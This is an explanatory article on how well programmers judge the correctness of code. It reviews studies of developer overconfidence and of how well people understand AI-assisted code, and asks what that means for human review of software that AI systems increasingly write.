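# Programmers' self-assessment of code correctness and human oversight of AI-written software

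## What does it take to know that a program is correct?

A program is correct when its behaviour matches its specification for every permitted input. Programmers seldom establish this for the code they release. They read it, test it and judge whether they are sure enough to let other people use it. The accuracy of those judgements is an old question in software engineering. It has become more pressing since 2025, as AI systems have come to write most of the new code at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI while people check the results.

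### One change, from request to release

Suppose a public library charges 25 cents for each day a book is late, up to $10. That rule is a specification, a statement of what a program should do, and nobody can call the program right or wrong without one. Specifications are often incomplete. This one leaves open whether days when the library is closed count as late.

A developer turns the rule into source code, the text in a programming language from which a computer runs a program. In the language Python, three lines are enough:

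```python
def late_fee(due, returned):
    days = (returned - due).days
    return min(25 * days, 1000)
```

The first line names the function (a reusable piece of a program) and its two inputs, the due date and the return date. The second counts the days between them. The third multiplies that count by 25 cents and gives back the product or 1,000 cents, whichever is smaller.

The developer then writes two tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A book three days late should cost 75 cents, and a book 60 days late should cost $10. A set of automated checks like these is called a test suite. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right, which here means the two expected fees that the developer worked out by hand from the library's rule. If the developer had instead run the function and copied its output into the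 tests as the expected fees, the tests would have passed however wrong the function was.

Both tests pass, so the developer opens a pull request, which submits the code change for review before it goes into the project. A colleague reads the three lines and the tests, finds nothing wrong and approves them. This check by someone other than the author is called code review. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges the change, and it ships in the new version of the library.

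A week later a reader returns a book four days early. The function counts −4 days late, takes the smaller of −100 and 1,000, and returns −100, so the library's system credits the reader with a dollar. The function has a bug, an error in the code that makes it depart from its specification, under which a book returned by its due date should cost nothing. The bug is also an escaped defect, because it passed every check and was found only after release.

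An AI coding agent can now do most of this work. It edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Someone at the library could give it the rule about late fees and receive a finished pull request with tests. People would then only state the request and review the change. But if one author writes both the function and the expected results, a single misreading of the rule can end up in both, and the tests will pass. The human developer's colleague may have faced the same difficulty.

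### Four claims about the same code

Someone who approves the late-fee function might say "I am confident in it", "I understand it", "it passes its tests" or "it is correct". People often use these statements interchangeably, but each can be true while the next one is false.

Confidence is a fact about the person, who can be sure that a program is correct without understanding it. Suppose a reviewer has approved dozens of changes from the same agent without any trouble, and approves this one after a glance. She is sincerely sure of it, but she could not tell a colleague what the function does with a book that comes back early.

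Understanding code, or comprehension, means knowing what it does and why, well enough to predict its behavior, repair it or change it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets a demanding standard for this, proposing that independent auditors examine AI developers orally on work for which the developers are responsible. To pass the part on software, developers must explain, without help from an AI, why the code works and how it should behave, including in edge cases (unusual inputs, such as the early return) and when it fails. They must also be able to compare what was specified with what they delivered, and defend the way they tested it. The audits have no track record yet, but the grading scheme is a useful account of what developers would have to demonstrate to support the claim "I understand this code." Bodkin and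 colleagues regard code review as mainly an effort to comprehend, citing a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge.

Suppose a second reviewer reads the third line of the function and sees that a negative count will produce a negative fee. She understands the function very well, but it fails the test she adds for an early return.

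The original suite, with its two tests, gives the remaining case, in which the function passes but is incorrect. This can happen because correctness covers the set *D* of all permitted inputs, while passing covers only the set *T* of inputs in the test suite.

- The function passes its tests if, for every input in *T*, the oracle accepts the output.
- The function is correct if, for every input in *D*, the output agrees with the specification.

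In the library's case, *T* holds two pairs of dates, while *D* holds more than 13 million pairs even if every date falls within a single decade. One failed test is enough to show that the program is incorrect, provided that the oracle is right. If a test passes, the program is correct for that input, and how much this suggests about other inputs depends on how the tester chose the one tested.

For code this small, a short argument can cover every pair of dates. The repaired function replaces the last line with `return max(0, min(25 * days, 1000))`, so the fee can never fall below zero. If the book comes back on or before the due date, `days` is zero or negative and the fee is zero. From 1 to 40 days late, `25 * days` is between 25 and 1,000 cents, and the function returns it unchanged. Beyond 40 days, it exceeds 1,000 cents and the fee stays at $10. All three results match the library's rule.

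Knowing that the function is correct therefore required a specification, an understanding of the code and an argument that covered every permitted input. The argument also depends on assumptions, for instance that Python subtracts dates properly and that the rest of the library's system supplies the right dates. Large programs have too many cases for anyone to check by hand like this, so developers mostly rely on tests, reading the code and their own sense of being sure.

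A program can be correct without anyone knowing it, so the repaired function would be just as correct if nobody had read or tested it. A correct program can also fail to do what the library wants. If the staff had meant to exclude days when the building is closed but the specification left that out, the function would match the specification and still charge the wrong people.

These distinctions also matter when reading AI companies' own reports. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark rightly separate correctness from comprehension when they say that good code has to work and that another engineer has to be able to understand it and build on it. Their evidence that code by Claude, the company's AI model, "works" is that staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, and that its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached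 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged which sessions were successful, and one condition was that the user had not needed to make corrections. This is good evidence that users accept Claude's work more often, but weaker evidence that the code is correct, since a developer who overlooks a bug will not correct it. It is also little evidence that developers understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the rate at which people intervene does not distinguish those who understand the generated code from those who respond only to its output and its failures.

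### Calibration

A self-assessment is a programmer's own judgement of whether code is correct, or of how well they understand it. If the programmer gives a confidence level, such as "90% sure", other people can check it against the results. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that turn out right. It has to be measured over many functions, because the result for one function can't show whether "90% sure" was justified.

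The table gives invented figures for a programmer who judges 100 functions and says "90% sure this is correct" about half of them and "50% sure" about the other half.

| Stated confidence | Functions judged | Functions that were correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | +20 points |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 70% | −20 points |
| 70% (average) | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0 |

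The programmer in the first row is 90% sure but right on only 35 of 50 functions, or 70%, which is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because someone who really was right 90% of the time would get 35 or fewer of 50 independent functions right less than once in ten thousand attempts.

In the bottom row, average confidence and the share of correct functions are both 70%, but only because the programmer was overconfident about one half of the functions and equally underconfident about the other. The functions the programmer felt sure about were correct exactly as often as the ones that seemed as likely to be wrong as right, so the programmer's confidence did not indicate which code was wrong.

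A second programmer might give the same two answers equally often but be right on 45 of the 50 functions rated at 90% and on 25 of the 50 rated at 50%. The total is again 70 correct functions out of 100, and average confidence is again 70%. The difference matters when a team has time to recheck only half the code and starts with the functions the programmer was least sure about. Each programmer has 30 faulty functions. The recheck covers 25 of the second programmer's but only 15 of the first's, which is what the team could expect from choosing 50 functions at random.

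Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and good calibration does not ensure it. A third programmer who said "70%" about each of the 100 functions would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the team decide where to look. A study that reports only average confidence and average accuracy therefore leaves out discrimination, which anyone deciding which code to check needs to know about.

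Any such table also depends on someone judging which functions were correct. If a researcher does this by running a larger test suite, "correct" in the third column means "passed the researcher's tests", and the calibration figures are only as reliable as those tests.

### Who writes the code now

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* (April 2026) that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous fall. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merges, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

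The three numbers do not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic counts lines of production code that it can trace to Claude; its leaders have given figures of 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Brockman gave his figure in a remark at a conference, and Pichai did not explain in his post what counts as AI-generated. All three companies are also unusual, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the industry remains unmeasured. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Pichai no longer considers the number relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality.

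Daily work at these companies has changed along with the share. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely by directing Claude and reviewing its work. The company warns that line counts almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, but more lines still mean more code to check. At an unchanged reading speed, reviewing eight times as much code would take sixteen hours a day instead of two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, while people still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

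Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to check, an agent that cuts the writing time to nothing lets the team work at most five times as fast. Any further gain has to come from spending less time on checking, so a company in a hurry has a reason to shorten it.

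A reviewer also starts with less knowledge of the code than the person who wrote it. The developer who wrote the late-fee function had to decide how to count the days, and learned about the function by doing so. A reviewer has to work out those decisions from the finished code. Hanford (2026), in *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?*, describes developers who move from one stream of such judgements to another, reconstructing more intent at a faster pace while remaining accountable for defects.

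## How well do programmers judge the code they write themselves?

For decades before AI assistants existed, teachers and researchers compared programmers' judgements of their own code with how well it worked. They mostly found programmers overconfident, though the degree depended on who the programmers were and what they had to do. Judging AI-written code is a different task, but these findings are the baseline for it.

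### Binary search

The classic case is binary search, a method for finding a value in a sorted list. The program checks the middle item and discards the lower half of the list if that item is too small, or the upper half if it is too large. It repeats this on the remaining items until it finds the value or has none left to check. Searching a list of a billion items takes only about 30 steps. Students learn the method in introductory courses, and the code is about a dozen lines long.

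The computer scientist Jon Bentley, author of *Programming Pearls*, asked professional programmers in courses to write a binary search. They had a couple of hours and could use any language. At the end, almost all said their programs were correct. They then spent half an hour checking the code with test cases, and about 90% found bugs in their own programs. Over a hundred programmers did the exercise in several classes, with much the same result each time.

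Bentley's programmers misjudged their code at first, but they found the bugs themselves as soon as they looked. People often retell this as a story about ability rather than judgement. According to Programming Praxis' *Binary Search* (2009), for example, 90% of professionals "cannot write a proper implementation" in two hours.

This was a classroom exercise, not a controlled experiment, but other people have had similar results. In *binary search*, a programmer who writes as mdnahas describes giving the exercise to job candidates, most of whom had a master's degree. More failed than succeeded, and the most common mistake was code that worked on three or more items but looped forever on two.

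The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer works through a bug of this kind in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*. His first attempt marks the ends of the part still to search with two positions, `i` and `j`, and rounds their average down to get the midpoint `m`. If the item at `m` is no larger than the target, the program sets `i` to `m`; otherwise, it sets `j` to `m`. It stops when `i` and `j` are equal.

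Suppose the list is two zeros and the target is 1. `i` starts at 1 and `j` at 2, so `m` is 1.5 rounded down, which is 1. The item at position 1 is no larger than the target, so the program sets `i` to 1 again and repeats the same step forever. Meyer's next three attempts look just as plausible, and each fails on a list of one or two items.

### The bug in the proved version

Bentley also published a binary search of his own, which he proved correct and then tested. In June 2006 the Google engineer Joshua Bloch announced that it contained a bug. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explains that he had written the same bug into the standard library of the programming language Java, where it lay unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The faulty line computes the midpoint:

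```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

A Java `int` has 32 bits, and the largest number it can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The positions `low` and `high` always fit, but their sum may not. Take an array (a numbered list) of 2³⁰ + 1 items, with positions from 0 to 1,073,741,824, and search for the last one. The search narrows until `low` and `high` are both 1,073,741,824, and then the arithmetic goes wrong:

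```
low + high                 =  2,147,483,648   (one too many for an int)
what the computer stores   = -2,147,483,648
half of that               = -1,073,741,824
```

The sum has overflowed, which means that it has passed the largest number and wrapped round to the most negative one. No array has an item at a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error. In the language C the result is unpredictable. One repair is to add half the distance between the two positions to the lower one:

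```java
int mid = low + ((high - low) / 2);
```

Here `high - low` is zero, so `mid` is correctly 1,073,741,824. The calculation never overflows, because `low` stays between 0 and `high`, inclusive, while the search is running, so neither the difference nor the final sum can exceed `high`.

Even Bloch's account of the bug had small errors. He wrote that the bug can appear in arrays of 2³⁰ items or more, but in his code an array of exactly 2³⁰ items is safe. Its last position is 1,073,741,823, and twice that is 2,147,483,646, which still fits in a signed 32-bit integer. His first fix for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee. He corrected it in 2008, after an engineer at Nokia pointed this out.

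How far the episode counts against Bentley is open to argument. Meyer notes that Bentley, in his 1983 column *Programming pearls*, called his proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would show that the program was free of "word overflow". Word Aligned's *Stop the clock, squash the bug* calls Bloch unfair, since one of Bentley's exercises was about the effect of word size, and since the bug does not exist in languages such as Python, whose integers can grow as large as memory allows. These are fair points about the proof, which was sound for the integers of mathematics. As evidence about self-assessment, though, they make the case more troubling. Bentley knew that sums could overflow, and he had raised the question in print, yet the faulty line stood for two decades. (Tests did not help, because arrays that large were out of reach in the 1980s.)

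### Arithmetic that looks familiar

The overflow happened because computer arithmetic differs from the arithmetic people learn at school. Floating point, the format in which computers store fractions and very large numbers, differs in many more ways. It works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The most common version keeps about 16 digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. The format also has special values, including infinity and NaN ("not a number"), which is the result of dividing zero by zero.

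In *Do Developers Understand IEEE Floating Point?*, Dinda and Hetland (2018) gave an anonymous quiz to 199 people, mostly in science and engineering. Contacts at universities and national laboratories forwarded the recruitment email. Over a third of the participants were PhD students, a quarter were faculty and 12% were software engineers. About three quarters had some formal training in floating point.

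The main part of the quiz had 15 questions, most of them with a short piece of code and a claim about it. Participants answered "true", "false" or "don't know". Dinda and Bernat (2021) later reported another 352 people's answers to the same quiz in *Comparing the Understanding of IEEE Floating Point Between Scientific and Non-scientific Developers*. More than half of this second group were software engineers. For each of six questions, the table gives the share of each group that answered correctly.

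| Claim about floating-point numbers | Right answer | Scientific group | Software group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `((a + b) - a) == b` is always true | False | 80% | 90% |
| A program gets a warning by default when an operation gives an exceptional result | False | 69% | 74% |
| `(a + 1.0) == a` can be true | True | 55% | 73% |
| Two values that are both zero can be unequal | False | 59% | 49% |
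| `a == a` is always true | False | 17% | 44% |
| `1.0/0.0` gives a value other than NaN | True | 12% | 21% |

The fifth claim is false because NaN does not equal anything, including itself. The sixth is true because the result is infinity. The difference between infinity and NaN matters in practice because an infinity can disappear in later steps and leave an ordinary-looking number in the output, while a NaN usually stays in the output, where somebody may notice it.

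On average, the scientific group got 8.5 of the 15 questions right and 4.0 wrong, and said "don't know" to 2.3. Dinda and Hetland describe this as only slightly better than chance, since guessing every answer would give an average score of 7.5. That is a little harsh, because a "don't know" scored nothing, while a guess would have scored half a point on average. Participants were right on 68% of the questions they did answer.

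Dinda and Hetland also conclude that many developers think they understand floating point when they do not. They inferred confidence from how rarely people chose "don't know", rather than asking for it directly. This is a rough measure, since a person who is 60% sure may well answer anyway when there is no penalty for being wrong. The pattern across questions is more convincing. On whether `a == a` is always true, one of the two questions people did worst on, 77% of the scientific group were wrong and only 5.5% said they did not know, the lowest share for any question.

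The same people were much more cautious in another part of the quiz, about compilers. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the machine, and programmers can tell it to rearrange arithmetic to make a program faster, which sometimes breaks the floating-point standard. Participants answered "don't know" more than two thirds of the time when asked about four such optimisations. For the suggestively named "fast-math" option, 29% knew that it could break the standard, 3% were wrong and 66% said they did not know. So these developers could recognise their ignorance when a question was plainly technical, but they failed to do so when it looked like school arithmetic.

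Experience helped only a little. Participants who had built programs of more than a million lines still missed four of the 15 questions on average. Those with formal training in floating point answered about one more question correctly than those without it. Participants trained in the physical sciences, or in engineering fields other than electrical and computer engineering, scored no better than chance, although they are probably among the heaviest users of floating point.

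Dinda and Bernat's software group did better, with 10.0 right, 3.4 wrong and 1.2 "don't know". The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but recruitment may explain part of it. Dinda and Bernat advertised the quiz on programming news sites, where it probably attracted people interested in the subject, and the earlier paper, which explains the answers, was already public. They still judge both groups overconfident. The software group gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as "don't know" answers.

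### Stated confidence and actual results

Students are the easiest programmers to ask how confident they are in their code, because their courses already test their work. In *Exploring Students' Self-Confidence in Their Programming Solutions*, Strickroth (2024) collected confidence ratings in a first-semester Java course at LMU Munich in the winter of 2021/22, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Students could upload a solution and request an automatic syntax test, which checked whether the code was valid Java, and an automatic function test, which checked whether it did what the assignment asked. Before seeing a result, they used a slider to rate their confidence of passing from 1 ("very uncertain") to 100 ("very certain"). The data cover 371 students and 1,867 ratings.

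Students' average confidence rating for the function tests was 81, but only 51% of the submissions passed. Students chose the maximum rating of 100 more than half the time, and 39% of those submissions failed. Confidence was weakly related to passing. Only 8% of the 26 submissions rated at 1 passed, and the correlation between confidence and passing was 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Strickroth considers this too weak for reliable predictions about individual submissions. The students were poorly calibrated and could discriminate only slightly between submissions that passed and those that failed.

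The 30-point gap between confidence and results is only a rough measure of overconfidence. Students were not asked for a probability, so a student who set the slider to 81 was not necessarily predicting an 81% chance. They typically set it in three or four seconds. A function test could also fail because of a typing error in the output, which a human marker might have forgiven.

People who build spreadsheets mostly do not think of themselves as programmers, although every formula they enter is a small program. Panko's *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* collects audits of 88 spreadsheets from real use, 94% of which contained errors. In the audits that counted individual cells, about 5% of cells were wrong. Such low error rates per cell help explain how a careful person can still be overconfident. A developer who gets 98% of formulas right could reasonably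 be sure of each one, but if the errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has only a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of having no errors.

Panko's first experiment found strong overconfidence among spreadsheet developers. In the second, Panko told one group what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same task. The warning reduced their overconfidence and somewhat reduced their errors, but Panko judged the improvement too small to make spreadsheet development safe. This is roughly what one would expect, since knowing the general error rate doesn't reveal which cell is wrong.

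Programmers also have to judge how well their own checking works, because a team that picks a weak method will miss bugs that another method would have caught. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020), in *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, examined this with 32 final-year computer science students in Madrid. The students learned three techniques:

- Equivalence partitioning sorts the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and tests examples from each group.
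- Branch testing chooses inputs that make the program take each of its possible paths at every decision.
- Code reading by stepwise abstraction means working out what each small part of the code does, and building up from there to a description of the whole.

Each student used every technique once, on three C programs of more than 200 lines with seven planted faults each. The researchers then asked the students which technique they had found the most faults with. Of the 23 students who returned the questionnaire, 11 named the wrong one. On average, they had found 31 percentage points fewer of the faults with the technique they named than with their best one, or about two faults out of seven.

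Of the 23 answers, 12 were correct. That is a little better than the one third expected from picking at random among three techniques, but with so few students Vegas and colleagues could not rule out chance. A replication gave similar results. It also suggested that students had judged each technique by how well they thought they had applied it, without considering that the technique itself might have weaknesses.

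### Where the false confidence comes from

One likely cause is that people test the cases they have already thought of. The developer of the late-fee function never tried a book that came back early. The job candidates' searches that looped forever on a list of two items would have passed a test on a list of ten. Strickroth's data fit this explanation. In the 264 cases where a student requested the function test for an assignment twice, only 6% passed the first time, but 56% passed the second. Strickroth interprets this to mean that confident students who failed did so mostly because of small mistakes or edge cases they had not expected, and that most of them could then fix the code.

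Missing feedback probably matters as well. The Munich students judged syntax far better than function, with an average confidence of 87 and a pass rate of 89% on syntax. Programming editors mark invalid code as people type it, so anyone using one mostly knows whether the syntax is valid before requesting the test. Students get no comparable feedback when a valid program does the wrong thing.

Programmers get especially little feedback on the quality of their tests. Lucrédio, Vincenzi and colleagues point out in *Test case quality* (2023) that nobody knows how effective a test is until it finds a bug. In the Madrid experiment, students wrote tests but then ran a set supplied by the researchers instead, so they never saw how many faults their own tests would have caught. When they read code, they at least knew how many faults they had reported. Vegas and colleagues suggest that this is why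 the students' perceptions matched reality somewhat better for code reading than for the two testing techniques, though the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

The hardest cause to deal with is a gap in knowledge that the programmer does not know about. Research on "atoms of confusion", tiny patterns of code that people often misread, has produced some clear examples. In the original experiment, 73 participants read C programs of about four lines and wrote down what each one would print. The researchers confirmed that 15 of the 19 patterns they suspected caused more mistakes than plainer code that did the same thing.

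In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues then asked 14 programmers to explain their reasoning as they each worked through eight of these programs. One program stored the number `013` and printed it. A student reasoned that the leading zero had no effect, so the answer was 13. But in C, a leading zero means the number is in base 8, so the program prints 11 (one eight plus three).

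Some participants also gave right answers for wrong reasons. A professional who wrote C++ library code had to evaluate `0 && 1 || 2`, where `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", and any number except zero counts as true. He believed that C gives the two operators equal priority and works from left to right, but C gives `&&` higher priority. Both rules make this expression true, so his correct answer did not show him his mistake. If the expression had been `2 || 1 && 0`, his rule would have made it false, while in C it is true. A programmer can keep a misunderstanding like this through years of successful work if they never encounter code that exposes it. Gopstein and colleagues conclude that experiments that record only answers may underestimate how much people misunderstand.

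Strickroth mentions another possible explanation, the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate themselves because they lack the skill to see their mistakes. The study did not test this explanation, which also fits poorly with the binary search story because Bentley and Bloch were both experts.

### Professionals, tools and time

Most of these results come from students, or from quizzes that people answered without a computer. They may not apply to professionals, who have compilers, test suites and colleagues, and can take another day if they need it.

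The evidence suggests that experience and tools help programmers avoid or find mistakes. Students made 14 of the 17 mistakes in Gopstein and colleagues' think-aloud study, or mistakes on 35% of the programs they read, compared with 4% for the nine professionals. The software group did better than the scientists on floating point. In one pair of spreadsheet experiments that Panko lists, 24% of the spreadsheets by business students with at least 250 hours of experience contained errors, compared with 35% for those with little or none, although both groups were small. Tools would also have changed the quiz results, since anyone with a C compiler can find out in a minute what `013` prints. Bentley's professionals were nearly all sure of their code, but half an hour of testing was enough to show them otherwise.

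But a tool only helps if the developer thinks to use it, and a developer who is certain that `a == a` is always true has no reason to check. Extra time doesn't necessarily help either. The students in Madrid had four hours for each program, more than they needed, and about half of them still misjudged their own results. Panko's audits examined spreadsheets in real use and found errors in a larger share of them than in any of the experiments, perhaps because real spreadsheets tend to be bigger. Bloch was an expert writing code for a library that other programmers relied on, and he was shocked to learn of the overflow.

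The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply the students' percentages to professional teams, but it gives no reason to trust professionals' confidence. None of these studies asked working developers how sure they were of finished changes and then counted the defects found later, which would be the most direct way to measure calibration on the job. Such a study would be slow, since a bug like the one in Java's library can take nine years to appear.

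## Do developers understand code they produced with AI, and do they notice when they do not?

On average, people seem to understand code they produced with AI less well than code they wrote themselves, but better than code they have never seen. Many notice the difference. This evidence comes from small experiments, and most participants were students. Researchers measured understanding in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

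### Cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to taking on debt, because a team saves time now but loses time later, when the code is hard to change. Software engineers call this technical debt. Cognitive debt is a similar idea about people's understanding of software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their current or future work requires.

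The size of the debt therefore depends on what work the code later needs. If nobody at the library can explain how the late-fee function counts days, this causes no problem while the rule stays the same. But if the library decides to stop charging for days when it is closed, someone has to work out the function before changing it. The team also may not be in debt when one developer doesn't understand the code, if a colleague does. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) treats cognitive debt as a property of teams, the erosion of their shared understanding of a system. Other researchers apply the term to individuals, and some use it to mean something different, a general decline in thinking skills.

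In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) found cases of comprehension debt in 621 diary entries by 207 students working in teams on an eight-week project. One student used AI-generated code that worked well at first, but later struggled with even the simplest syntax of the language when trying to change it. Another rewrote generated code before using it to make sure they understood it. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources by practitioners, and concluded that comprehension debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. Diaries and blog posts are good evidence that comprehension debt occurs, but they can't show how much understanding people lose.

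### Planted errors in familiar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the loss of comprehension in an experiment with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one program alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and later searched both for errors, along with a third program they had never seen. In this crossover design, everyone works under every condition, so a difference between conditions can't simply reflect stronger programmers in one group.

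The programs were single Java methods, which are functions inside a larger program. One removed the last line break from a text, another converted percentages to grades, and the third calculated invoices. The researchers varied which program each participant wrote alone, wrote with the assistant or only read about. Participants read each task description before learning which of these they would do, so that expecting help would not make them read less carefully. They could search the web with or without the assistant. If a program failed the researchers' tests, the participant got a hint and tried again.

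The researchers had not told participants that they would work with the code again. They now inserted four mutations, or small deliberate errors, in each participant's two programs. In the late-fee function, a mutation might change `25 * days` to `25 * (days + 1)`, which would charge 25 cents for a book returned on its due date. The unseen program, a finished solution to the third task, had five mutations. Participants then searched all three programs for the errors without outside help.

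| | Written alone | Written with the assistant | Never seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Places wrongly marked as errors (all participants) | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per mutation found, unadjusted | 37.1 s | 60.4 s | 108.5 s |
| Time per mutation found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

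The adjusted times come from a statistical model that allows for differences in tasks, order and experience. The model gives clear evidence that participants did better on their AI-assisted code than on unseen code. The advantage of code written alone over assisted code is less certain. Participants needed an estimated 22% less time per mutation on code they wrote alone, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 38%.

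The assistant cut average programming time from almost 25 minutes to less than 15, and participants lost only half a minute of that saving in the later search for mutations. More worryingly, they overlooked 28 of the 140 mutations in their assisted programs, compared with 16 of 140 in the programs they wrote alone.

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the mutations in their own code by remembering the original, but only 34% of those in the assisted code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. Programmers forget their code over time, so the advantage of having written it may be smaller after six months than within a single session.

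The tasks were also much smaller than most professional work. The assistant was Qwen3-32B, a modest open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants with a stronger model would have less reason to step in and might learn less about the code. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might also write code closer to what developers expect, which would be easier to follow.

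People who kept more of the assistant's code took longer to find mutations, as did people who copied more of the task description into their prompts, and those who did more of both were especially slow.

### What the participants thought they understood

Before the search, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each program they had produced. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 rated both programs the same, 12 rated the one they had written alone higher, and 3 rated the AI-assisted one higher.

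The scale was too coarse to show that more than half of them noticed no difference. Twenty-four of the 33 gave the top rating, 5, to the program they had written alone. Anyone who thought they understood both programs very well, but one slightly better, had to rate both 5. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since each extra point went with about 20% less time per mutation.

At the end, the researchers revealed the study's purpose and interviewed the participants again. All of them now agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. But by then they had seen their results and knew what the researchers were looking for, so their earlier ratings are better evidence.

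Participants understood the assisted programs less but do not seem to have checked them more thoroughly. Screen recordings show that 27 people ran the test suite on their assisted program and 25 ran it on their unassisted one. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Learning a new library

A developer who uses AI to work with unfamiliar technology may also fail to learn that technology, and so be less able to judge later code that uses it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

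Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. (Keeping AI away from the other group was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.)

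The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors). Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the extra debugging practice that people without AI got. They typically ran into three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group, and resolving some of those errors required learning how Trio works.

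Scores within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
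| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three rows averaged 33%. Whether people pasted the assistant's code or typed it out themselves made no notable difference, so the thinking was probably what helped.

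However, the participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, and might have scored well anyway. The 86% comes from only two people. The habits in the table are worth testing, but the table does not prove that a developer who adopts them will learn more.

Here too, people had some idea of what they had missed. Participants without AI reported learning more than those with it, and some in the AI group said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they answered these questions after the quiz, which may have made them aware of the gaps.

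### When the averages show little loss

Two other experiments found no clear difference in average comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. They wrote the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor and answers questions in a chat. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

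This is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm, because fifteen people are too few to rule out a substantial loss. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application by the second round and should have scored higher, which could have hidden a real loss. Practice may also account for some of the gains in speed and tests.

Among students using Copilot, the half with higher comprehension scores switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as the other half. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring half. As with Shen and Tamkin's table, these results may partly reflect existing differences between the students.

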